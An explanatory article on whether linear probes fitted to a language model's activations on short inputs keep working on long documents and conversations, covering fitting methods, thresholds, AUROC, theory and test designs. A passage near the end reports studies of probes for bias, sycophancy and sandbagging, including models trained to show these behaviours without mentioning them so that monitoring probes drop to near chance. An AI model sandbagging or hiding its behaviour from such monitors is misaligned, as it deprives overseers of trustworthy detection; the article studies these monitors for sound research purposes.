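# Do linear probes of neural network representations generalise from isolated inputs to long natural contexts?

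## What a linear probe is, and what changes when the text gets longer

A linear probe is a small statistical model that detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement, from the internal activity of a neural network. It multiplies each number in the network's internal state by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for the concept. Researchers usually fit the weights on short text (single words, sentences, brief prompts) because it is easy to write and label. They then want to run the probe over documents, long answers and whole conversations, but it is not at all obvious that the same weights will work there. Many neuroscientists face a similar problem, because they map word meaning in the brain using isolated words and want the maps to hold for stories.

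The method comes from research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of image-classification networks, without changing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block measured, with almost no increases along the way.

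A later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than an earlier one, but the information becomes easier to use with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, which would warn a person in time if printed as an image but not if printed as raw computer code. A successful probe therefore shows that a network represents a concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect. A failed probe does not show that the concept is absent, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum misses. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe for whether the language model GPT-OSS-20B would succeed at a task scored 0.64 at the model's high reasoning setting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small nonlinear network scored 0.76.

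### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in each token's list, using information from that token and, through an operation called attention, from other tokens. In most text-generating models, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. It has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models.

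Because of attention, the activation for a word depends on the words before it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tracked this across the layers of GPT-2 small with 27 examples of negation. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scores as negative after the first layer and as positive some layers later. With a sentiment direction from logistic regression, every negated word changed sign between the first layer and the tenth; with a direction from a cruder method, 78% did. The activation that a probe reads at a deep layer therefore combines the word with whatever the network has already incorporated from the preceding text, and isolated training inputs contain almost no such text.

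The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes that sort true statements from false ones were most accurate in the middle layers of every model tested.

### The probe and how researchers fit it

For an activation *x*, the probe computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *x*, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add", and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the constant decides where along that direction the score crosses zero.

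The simplest way to find *w* is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. In a network whose activations have only two numbers, the positive sentences "The soup was superb" and "I loved the hotel" might give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (3, 2). The negative sentences "The soup was cold" and "I hated the hotel" might give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting gives *w* = (2, 1). The point halfway between the means is (2, 1.5), and its weighted sum is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 5.5, so setting *b* = −5.5 makes the score zero there. The four sentences then score 3.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −3.5. A new sentence at (3, 1) scores 1.5, so the probe classifies it as positive.

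Papers set the constant differently, and the choice can change how a probe classifies sentences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses the halfway point, as in the example. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which builds each probe from 1,600 sentences, uses no constant, so the boundary is *w* · *x* = 0. That works if the activations lie evenly around zero. In the toy network, this boundary would classify all four sentences as positive, since their raw sums are 9, 7, 4 and 2.

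The other common method is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the total of −log(the probability given to the correct label) over all training examples. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem has no false minima where the fitting could get stuck. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights and often rescale the activations first. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each number in the activation to zero mean and unit variance and applies the same rescaling to new samples. The rescaling constants, like the weights, therefore come from the training text and stay the same when the probe is applied to longer text.

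The two methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. A standard measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Tigges and colleagues fitted both methods to adjectives in a template for film reviews and got 0.991 in the first layer of GPT-2 small. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which studies the priority a model gives to instructions from different sources, reports an average of 0.069 across layers.

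*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains one way this can happen. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression may adjust its weights to cancel the unrelated feature. This separates the training examples better but moves the probe away from the truth direction. The difference between means avoids this problem, but it includes anything else that differs on average between the two classes. If the true statements in the training set happen to be longer, for example, *w* will partly reflect length. Matched pairs help, because whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction. Two probes can therefore do equally well on their training sentences and still point in different directions, and we can't tell from those sentences alone which one will keep working in a document.

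### Where in the text to read

A text of 500 tokens has 500 activations at each layer, so the user of a probe has to choose which to read. The last token is a reasonable choice because attention carries information forward, so its activation can contain information from the earlier tokens. Scoring every token shows where in the text the concept appears. To get a single score for the whole text, the user has to combine the token scores, for example by averaging them.

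A model can represent a concept at a token where a reader would not expect to find it. Tigges and colleagues had a model classify one-sentence film reviews, then erased the sentiment direction from its activations. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and erasing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model had evidently stored a summary of the clause at the comma, which has no sentiment of its own.

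No single choice of which tokens to probe is best in general. The research group EleutherAI compared probes that average across tokens with probes that read only the last token, on two collections of classification tasks. Averaging mostly did better on one collection and the last token on the other. The two methods have little room to differ on a five-word sentence, but in a document the last token may be thousands of tokens from the passage of interest, and an average may consist almost entirely of unrelated text.

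### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

To turn a score into a decision, a probe needs a threshold above which it classifies the concept as present. For example, a probe for harmful prompts might score five harmful chatbot prompts at 3.1, 2.4, 1.7, 0.6 and −0.4, and five harmless ones at 0.9, −0.2, −1.1, −1.8 and −2.5. With a threshold of 0, the probe misses one of the five harmful prompts, a miss rate of 20%, and flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 20%. (Technical papers mostly call these the "false negative rate" and "false positive rate".) Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm but increases the miss rate to 40%.

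The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because real attacks are very rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for every attack.

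AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) defines the curve as a plot of the share of positives caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The ten prompts make 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful one scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

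Suppose the same ten requests arrive inside long documents, and the extra text lowers every score by 2. The AUROC is still 0.88 because the order has not changed, but the miss rate at the old threshold of 0 rises from 20% to 60%. If the documents instead reversed the sign of every score, the AUROC would drop to 0.12, and moving the threshold would not fix the probe. A study that reports only the AUROC on long text therefore leaves open whether the old threshold still works, and one that reports only the miss rate leaves open whether the threshold or the direction failed.

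### The same tool in brain research

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from features of what the person is seeing, hearing or reading. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the procedure. Experimenters record brain activity and represent the stimulus at each moment as a list of numbers, which for language capture the meaning of the words. For each voxel, of which a typical scan has around 100,000, they fit a regression from those numbers to the response. The regression penalises large weights and includes delayed copies of the features, because blood flow lags behind the stimulus. Experimenters then test the predictions on recordings not used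 in the fitting. The weights describe the voxel's tuning, meaning the mix of features that would produce its strongest response.

An encoding model also uses a weighted sum, but in the opposite direction from a probe. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* distinguishes encoding, which goes from stimulus to brain response, from decoding, which goes from brain response to stimulus. A linear probe is a decoder for an artificial network. Earlier text disrupts a probe by changing the activations that go into the sum. If an encoding model's features describe single words, a word has the same features in a list and in a story, so earlier text instead disrupts the model by changing the response it is supposed to predict.

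Probing studies and brain-imaging studies make the same risky assumption when they use isolated inputs. Deniz, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Representations during Language Comprehension Are Affected by Context*, observe that imaging studies with isolated words and sentences implicitly assume that their results carry over to natural language, and that few studies had tested this.

### What "isolated" and "long" cover

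An isolated input is a word, sentence or short prompt with nothing relevant before it. A long natural context is connected text, such as a story, a document, a long answer or a conversation, in which the item of interest is one part. The boundary between short and long varies between studies. The stories used by Deniz and colleagues last 10 to 15 minutes and contain about 2,200 words each. Kramár and colleagues call an attack prompt "short" if it is under 10,000 tokens, and their "long" prompts of ordinary traffic average more than 900,000 tokens. A story is therefore a much easier test for a probe than a million tokens of code.

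Several things change at once between the two kinds of input:

- The text is longer. If a probe wrongly flags one token in a thousand, a 20-token sentence will usually pass clean, while a 2,000-token document will contain about two false flags.
- The relevant passage can be anywhere. Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at the start of a long prompt, at the end, or just before the last block of code.
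- Other subject matter surrounds the passage. Those same prompts consist almost wholly of software that has nothing harmful about it.
- Sentences refer back. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes an experiment with the Danish equivalent of "Her, he noticed", which is awkward alone and natural after "Peter overlooked all the shoplifters except Anne". Activity in a language area of the brain was lower when the earlier sentence was there.
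- In a conversation, the model may take on a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a dialogue about machine consciousness to a model, and a direction for factuality turned round on questions about the model's own experience while staying roughly stable on general ones.

Deniz and colleagues call all such differences "context" for brevity. Comparing isolated sentences with whole stories changes most of them at once, so a drop in performance alone is not enough to identify which change caused it.

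### Why not train on long text?

Linear probes are attractive as monitors mostly because they can take few resources to run and train. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Training data are also easy to produce, as long as they are short. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor, and that the standard recipe is to have a language model write them. Its probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, trained on conversations cut off at 1,024 tokens, came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed several times as many.

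When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe directly on long prompts, the cost of training rose 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the training run had to keep swapping them in and out.

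## What theory says a fixed direction needs in order to work in context

A frozen probe keeps the weights, layer and threshold it had when training ended. Whether it works on a document depends on how the surrounding text changes the activations it reads. Write *x* for the activation of an item, such as a sentence, in isolation, and *x*′ for its activation in context. Then

*x*′ = *x* + *s* + *d*

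where *s* is the average change over all items and *d* is what remains for this particular item. Applying the probe to both sides gives

new score = old score + *w* · *s* + *w* · *d*

Context therefore affects the probe's scores only through the parts of *s* and *d* that lie along *w*, so even a large change perpendicular to *w* leaves every score the same. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits representations in a similar but finer way, into an overall mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the text it belongs to, and a remainder.

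### Four ways for context to break a probe

The toy network from the previous section is enough to show the possible failures. In isolation, its activations were (4, 1) for the "superb" sentence, (2, 3) for "loved", (2, 0) for "cold" and (0, 2) for "hated". The probe had *w* = (2, 1), *b* = −5.5 and a threshold of 0. The table gives the probe's scores for the same four sentences when context changes their activations in different ways.

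| Effect of context | superb | loved | cold | hated | AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 1 | – |
| Shared shift | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −6.5 | 1 | New threshold |
| Added variation along *w* | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −6.5 | 0.75 | None with these activations |
| Class difference turned by 90° | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | New weights |
| Class difference reversed | −1.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | New weights |
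| Information at another token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Read another token |

**Shared shift.** Here context adds (−1, −1) to every activation, which lowers every score by 3. As with the harmful prompts inside long documents, only the threshold has to change, here to −3. If context had added (1, −2) instead, the scores would not have moved, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The loss of accuracy also depends on the share of scores that lie close to the threshold. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, bounds both error rates using this share and the size of the shift.

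**Added variation.** Suppose "superb" and "hated" appear in one document, which adds (−1, −1) to each, and "loved" and "cold" appear in another, which adds (1, 1). Within each document the positive sentence still scores higher, but across the two, "cold" outranks "superb". No choice of weights can rank "cold" below both positive sentences, because it now sits at (3, 1), on the straight line between them at (3, 0) and (3, 4). A change that is a shared shift within one document can thus be added variation across a collection, so a probe may do well when tested within documents and poorly when tested across them.

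A fixed direction can fail if context rotates or reverses the difference between the class means. Suppose the positive mean minus the negative mean is (2, 1) in isolation. If context rotates this difference to (−1, 2) without changing the spread around each mean, the difference is at right angles to *w* and the probe does no better than chance. Smaller rotations do less harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies moving probes from one model to a successor, shows that if the two classes form equal round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ leaves cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°. Beyond 90° the sign changes, and at 180° the probe ranks every positive sentence below every negative one. Something similar happened to the factuality direction in the conversations studied by Lampinen and colleagues.

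Both versions still contain the information, since a probe of the same form trained on the long text itself (a reference probe) could separate the classes perfectly, with weights (1, 1) after the 90° turn and (−2, −1) after the reversal.

**Information at another token.** Suppose the probe reads the last token of a document, and the activation there is (2, 2) whichever of the four sentences came earlier. Any classifier, linear or nonlinear, would then give all four sentences the same score. The sentiment may still be readable at an earlier token, such as the commas that Tigges and colleagues studied. Averaging over all tokens would include that token, but the other tokens would dilute its score.

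### Why isolated sentences do not settle the weights

A better *w* could prevent some of these failures, but isolated sentences often provide no basis for choosing it. The weights (1, 1) with *b* = −3.5 classify all four isolated sentences correctly, as the original weights do. After the 90° turn, the new weights still classify all four correctly, while the original weights get two wrong.

The problem is worst for directions that do not vary in training. Suppose the toy network has a third number that is 0 for every isolated sentence, but −1 in the first document of the added-variation case and 1 in the second. Any weight on this number fits the isolated sentences equally well. A weight of −3 would cancel the effect of both documents, because the first would change the score by −2 − 1 + 3 = 0 and the second by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The probe (2, 1, −3) would therefore work perfectly across the collection.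 Subtracting class means gives a weight of 0 instead, and so does logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because no other value fits the training data better.

Real activations leave far more room for this, because 80 training examples can differ from their average along at most 79 independent directions, while an activation may contain 4,096 numbers. Directions that vary only a little in training have nearly the same problem, and rescaling each number by its standard deviation can make it worse. If a number has a standard deviation of 0.01 on isolated sentences and context moves it by 1, the rescaled number moves by 100.

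Isolated data can also leave two concepts perfectly confounded. When a chatbot gets a plain factual question, the true answer is usually also the expected answer, so a probe for "true" and a probe for "expected" fit equally well. More questions of this kind would not separate the two concepts, but Lampinen and colleagues did so by adding training questions that came after an instruction to answer everything with its opposite.

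### Why a network might keep one direction

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text. If one of its later layers detects a concept by a weighted sum, it uses the same direction at token 10 and at token 10,000, and training on connected text encourages the network to keep the concept along that direction. This suggests that a consistent direction exists, though a probe fitted on isolated sentences may not find the one the network uses.

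In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model predicts text better if it tracks whether the text so far is truthful. They checked the premise on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event really happened. Of the mentions labelled with certainty, 2.1% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from one article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.090%. This supports the premise, though false mentions are so rare in news that tracking truthfulness may not improve prediction much there.

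The next step was to train small networks on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, as in "France's capital – Paris – Churchill's nationality – British". Otherwise both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading will predict the last token better. When the number of possible attributes is very large, the average gain is

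H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

The theoretical version of the network detects falsehood by cancellation. Attention adds a vector for the subject to a vector for the attribute. Parts of the two vectors cancel if the pair is true but not if it is false, so false pairs have a longer sum. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation, which can't measure length, but the network then rescales each activation to a fixed length, and this turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. In a simplified example, every activation has a constant part of length 1, and a false pair adds a mismatch of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length for a false pair is √5, so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the constant part to 1/√5, or about 0.45. For a true pair the constant part stays at 1, so a linear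 probe can separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the attribute token of their model, true and false pairs are linearly separable with the rescaling step but not without it.

When they trained all the parameters of a one-layer network with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute when the first pair was false. With ρ = 1, where the training data contained no false sequences, the direction did not appear. Larger networks trained on pairs of natural-language sentences showed the same pattern, although each was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

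The behaviour of Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, fits the theory. Two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct answer 4.55 times less likely than true sentences did. Moving the activations along the model's truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This is decent evidence against the idea that the difference between the true and false classes changes direction, at least over a few sentences, because the move should not have helped if the direction no longer represented truth after false context.

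The same theory, however, gives reason to expect the other failures. If the activation at a token also records whether the earlier text was truthful, then a false passage may push later statements towards "false", including true ones. This would shift the later statements within a document together and add variation across documents that differ in reliability. It is also uncertain which token will carry the information. In some of the artificial networks with more than one layer, the truth of the first pair was readable at its attribute and again at the next subject. In others it was readable only at the next subject, so a probe at the attribute would have found nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, and probably not the only one.

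### Evidence that activations change along a text

The main worry about fixed directions is that the statistics of activations depend on how much text came before. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using samples from the Pile, a large collection of text. The paper is mainly about sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many concept directions without labels, but the measurements also apply to probes.

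The researchers first estimated how many directions are in use at each position. They took the activations at a given position, such as token 200, from many different texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The estimate is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, which equals *k* if the activations spread evenly over *k* directions at right angles. In both models the estimate rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the activations within each text, so the increase comes from the order of the activations.

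They also tried to reconstruct a token's activation from a weighted sum of the previous 500 activations, which accounted for up to 80% of the variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 12% of evenly spread variance. Deep in a document, a probe may therefore mostly read information that the token shares with its context.

These results make shared shifts and added variation more likely. If some of the newly active directions overlap with *w*, they will change the probe's scores. The results are weak evidence about turned directions, because the mathematical model behind the estimate assumes a fixed set of concept directions whose strengths vary along the text. Lubana and colleagues did not fit a supervised probe at one position and test it at another, so the size of the effect on a real probe is unknown. The trend may also depend on the text. *Context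 Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gave a model random walks on a 36-node grid and found that effective dimensionality fell as the walks grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. A repetitive document might therefore add less variation than an ordinary one of the same length.

Another experiment with random walks looks like stronger evidence for turned directions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to random places on a grid or a ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, averaged each word's activations over a 50-token window, and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot took the shape of the grid or ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on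 opposite sides by layer 26, as the arrangement required.

The plots don't establish that a probe for "fruit" would fail here. They show the largest differences between words, and the fruit direction might survive among smaller ones. In a second experiment, on the days of the week, the old and new structures coexisted. The normal weekly cycle stayed in the two directions of largest variation, while the new, scrambled cycle appeared in the third and fourth. A probe that read only the first two directions would have kept working but would not have detected the new cycle.

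A later analysis suggests the reorganisation is more like an addition than a rotation. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the grid to attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that copy information from the previous token. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average activation for a word becomes the word's own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors. Applying this rule once to 16 random vectors produced a grid. In Llama, disabling the 32 heads that copy most strongly from the previous token disrupted the grid, while disabling 32 heads that look up what followed a word earlier in the text left it intact. The explanation is incomplete, because the copying heads are active from the start but the grid only becomes clear after many tokens.

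If the addition account is right, the original word vector is still in the sum, and the natural reading is that context adds variation, except when a word's neighbours depend on its class. Suppose positive and negative words alternate on a grid like the colours of a chessboard, so that every word has only neighbours of the opposite class. Under the mixing rule, with equal mixing over each class, both class means become the positive mean plus the negative mean, and the class difference vanishes. If words have only neighbours of their own class instead, the difference doubles. The clustering of false statements that Ravfogel and colleagues found in news articles would push natural text towards a larger difference, while a document that alternates claims with rebuttals would be closer to the chessboard.

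## How transfer from short to long inputs is tested

Theory leaves open which of these failures natural text will cause, so researchers have to run probes on long text and see. The basic test has five steps:

1. Fit the probe on isolated inputs.
2. Choose its layer and threshold on other isolated inputs.
3. Freeze the weights, layer and threshold.
4. Score the frozen probe on labelled long texts.
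5. Train a reference probe on separate long texts, and score it on the same texts as the frozen probe.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, ran a test of this kind but reported only AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. Their probe predicts whether a language model will recognise a word that has been split into several tokens. The word "advanced" is normally one token. When the researchers split it into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B continued almost exactly as it did after the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d" instead, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. They fitted a difference-of-means probe at an early layer on split words with no text before them. It scored 0.94 on new isolated words and 0.91 on new words inside Wikipedia sentences. A reference probe trained on words in sentences scored 0.97.

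Across 12 models, the frozen probe's score on words in sentences was always within 0.04 of its score on isolated words. Transfer got much worse at deeper layers, where the activation contained more information from the sentence. The test was fairly easy because the context was only a sentence and the researchers kept only the fifth of the words that the model recognised best and the fifth it recognised worst.

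### Four test designs

The most controlled design places the same item in filler text. An experimenter might score "The soup was superb" alone and then again in the middle of a washing-machine manual. Any difference between the item's two activations is then due to context, and the experimenter can vary the filler's length, position and topic one at a time. The long attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues built are of this kind. However, filler rarely refers to the item, whereas real documents do. Labels also need rechecking, because context can change the correct label. For example, "The soup was cold" is a complaint about onion soup but not about gazpacho. Busigin and Pinter therefore recomputed the label for every word in every sentence.

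Another option is to keep the context natural and ask a standard question after it. Lampinen and colleagues did this with replayed conversations, including one about chakras. The probe is applied to the same question each time, so any change in its score comes from the conversation. This design can't show whether a probe would detect a false statement in the conversation itself, because the probe is applied only to the question. It also needs many conversations, because asking a hundred questions after one conversation measures the effect of that conversation precisely but gives very little information about the effect of others.

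Annotators can also label natural text sentence by sentence or token by token, as in the news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues used. This comes closest to how a monitor would run, but the labels are harder to define. The only error in "Churchill was born in London in 1874" is "London", yet a sentence label marks every token as false, including the correct year. Sentences from one document also share its topic and style, so researchers have to hold out whole documents for testing. They should report AUROC both within and across documents to show whether differences between documents affect the score.

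A train-by-test table can use texts from any of these designs. Each row is a probe and each column is a test set, and the simplest version has a short and a long one of each. Busigin and Pinter reported three of the four cells. The missing cell, for a probe trained on long text and tested on short, helps to explain why a probe trained on short text fails on long. If the long-text probe does well on both lengths, a single direction works for both, and training on short text did not find it. If it fails on short text, the direction may differ between the two lengths, though training a probe on a mixture of both would be a stronger test.

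### Working out why a probe failed

In an invented example, a probe detects complaints in restaurant reviews by reading the last token of each sentence. Its AUROC is 0.95 on one-sentence reviews but 0.75 on sentences inside 2,000-word reviews.

The threshold can't have caused this fall in AUROC, but it may be causing further errors. For example, a probe might miss 12% of complaints in short reviews and flag 12% of the other sentences, then miss 63% and flag 10% at the same threshold in long reviews. Refitting the threshold on other long reviews would make both rates 32%. (These figures assume that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width.) The average of the two error rates rises from 12% to about 36% in long reviews, and refitting lowers it only to 32%, so most of the increase in this example has another cause.

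The researcher trains a reference probe and a text-only classifier on long reviews, then scores both on the same sentences as the frozen probe. The text-only classifier is a simple model, such as a logistic regression on word counts and text length, that has no access to the activations.

| Reference probe | Text-only classifier | Likely reason for the frozen probe's 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.60 | The information is there, but the weights are wrong for long text |
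| 0.76 | 0.60 | A weighted sum at this token can no longer separate the classes |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | Half of the fall is lost information and half is wrong weights |
| 0.94 | 0.93 | Unclear, because word counts alone could explain the reference probe's score |

In the third row, the fall of 0.20 has two equal parts. The reference probe also loses 0.10 (0.95 − 0.85), and better weights would recover the other 0.10 (0.85 − 0.75). In Busigin and Pinter's result, the frozen probe scored 0.03 lower in sentences than on isolated inputs, but the reference probe scored 0.03 higher, so the weights learned from isolated inputs fall 0.06 short of what a linear probe could achieve in sentences.

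In the second row, the information may still be present at another token or in a nonlinear form. The reference probe may also have had too little training data. If the probe's score is still rising as the researcher adds documents, the researcher can't yet conclude that the information is gone.

Another useful test is to train the text-only classifier on the short reviews. If its score also falls from 0.95 to 0.75 on the long ones, the original probe may have been detecting words like "cold" and "rude" even in the short reviews.

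### Two tests of length and filler

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, changed only the length of the input. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and sampled its answer 100 times. Their probes predicted the spread of those answers from the activations at the last token. They trained one probe on series of 10 to 20 numbers and another on series of 3 to 40, then tested both on series shorter than 10 or longer than 20. The second probe serves as a reference because it was trained on a wider range of lengths.

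The test measured coverage, the share of the model's answers that fell inside the probe's interval. A 90% interval should contain 90% of them. The probe trained on the narrower range of lengths missed its coverage targets by slightly more than the other, especially at lengths far from those in its training data. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the probes were small nonlinear networks and 40 numbers is a short text. Every number in the series is also relevant to the prediction, so the longer inputs contained no unrelated material.

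In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) changed the unrelated material instead. Their prompts pair each of eight nouns with an action word, continue with distracting text, and then ask for the action paired with one of the nouns. A linear probe at the end of the question predicts the correct action. The researchers scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the model. They used this score to detect wrong answers and compared it with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring actions.

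They then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference. Averaging the results for their six models gives the following advantages in AUROC over the model's confidence:

| Test condition | Mean advantage | Lowest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| New vocabulary | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 0.032 |
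| New amount of interference | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| New vocabulary and prose | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| New amount and prose | 0.073 | −0.149 |

The paper's headline figure is the probe's mean advantage in AUROC over the model's confidence across the three single changes, which was 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). New prose on its own reduced the probe's advantage only a little. However, the advantage would be the same if new prose had lowered the AUROC of both detectors by 0.2. Ravulapalli and colleagues report no reference probe trained on the new prose, so we can't tell how much of the available signal the frozen probe recovered. The entropy of the model's answer probabilities, another measure of its uncertainty, was harder to beat than its confidence. In a larger comparison without any change of text, the probe's advantage over entropy was only 0.025, and the interval included zero.

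### Text that gives the answer away

A probe can score well by detecting words that accompany a concept, and those words may be missing or far away in a long document. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The text often contains explicit evidence of such behaviour, for example in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

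The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 is no better than guessing. The extra training changed the models as well as the text, which may account for some of the gap. A monitor that detects suspicious system prompts is still useful when such a prompt is present.

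*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A fall this large is a bit suspicious, because a score that far below 0.5 means the probe ranks the two classes almost completely in reverse. Removing the words must therefore have left or created some other difference between the classes. The paper also compares harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, which is a cleaner control because nothing has to be deleted.

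Ravulapalli and colleagues built a similar control into their task by keeping the list of nouns and actions fixed and changing only the noun in the question. A probe that only detected which actions were in the prompt, or which action came last, would be right one time in eight. Their probes beat that rate by 37 percentage points on average.

Probes can rely on text length as a surface cue. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), probes estimated how many separate propositions a text contains from its embedding, a single list of numbers representing the whole text. The token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference counts, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. After the researchers controlled for length, all three probes still correlated detectably with the reference counts, but the token count did not. A transfer test needs the same control whenever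 positive documents tend to be longer than negative ones.

### Choosing the layer and checking the labels

Reporting only the best layer's test score tends to overstate how well a probe works. Suppose a network has 32 layers, a frozen probe's true AUROC is 0.75 at every layer, and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative texts. Chance typically moves each measured score by about 0.03, so the best of 32 independent scores would be around 0.82. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but researchers can easily avoid it by choosing the layer on other data.

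Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted their main probes on one third of the trials, chose the layer on another third and tested on the rest. The chosen layer changed between repeated runs in 10 of 16 models, which suggests that the best layer in any one sample depends partly on chance. Busigin and Pinter instead chose the layer with a separate experiment, swapping activations between words to find where the network combines the pieces.

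In a strict test of short-to-long transfer, the researcher should train the probe and choose its layer and threshold using only short inputs, since using long ones would tune the probe to long text in advance. Kramár and colleagues had no long prompts in their training data or in the validation data they used to set thresholds. A researcher who has a few long texts can tune the probe on them, but should report that result separately.

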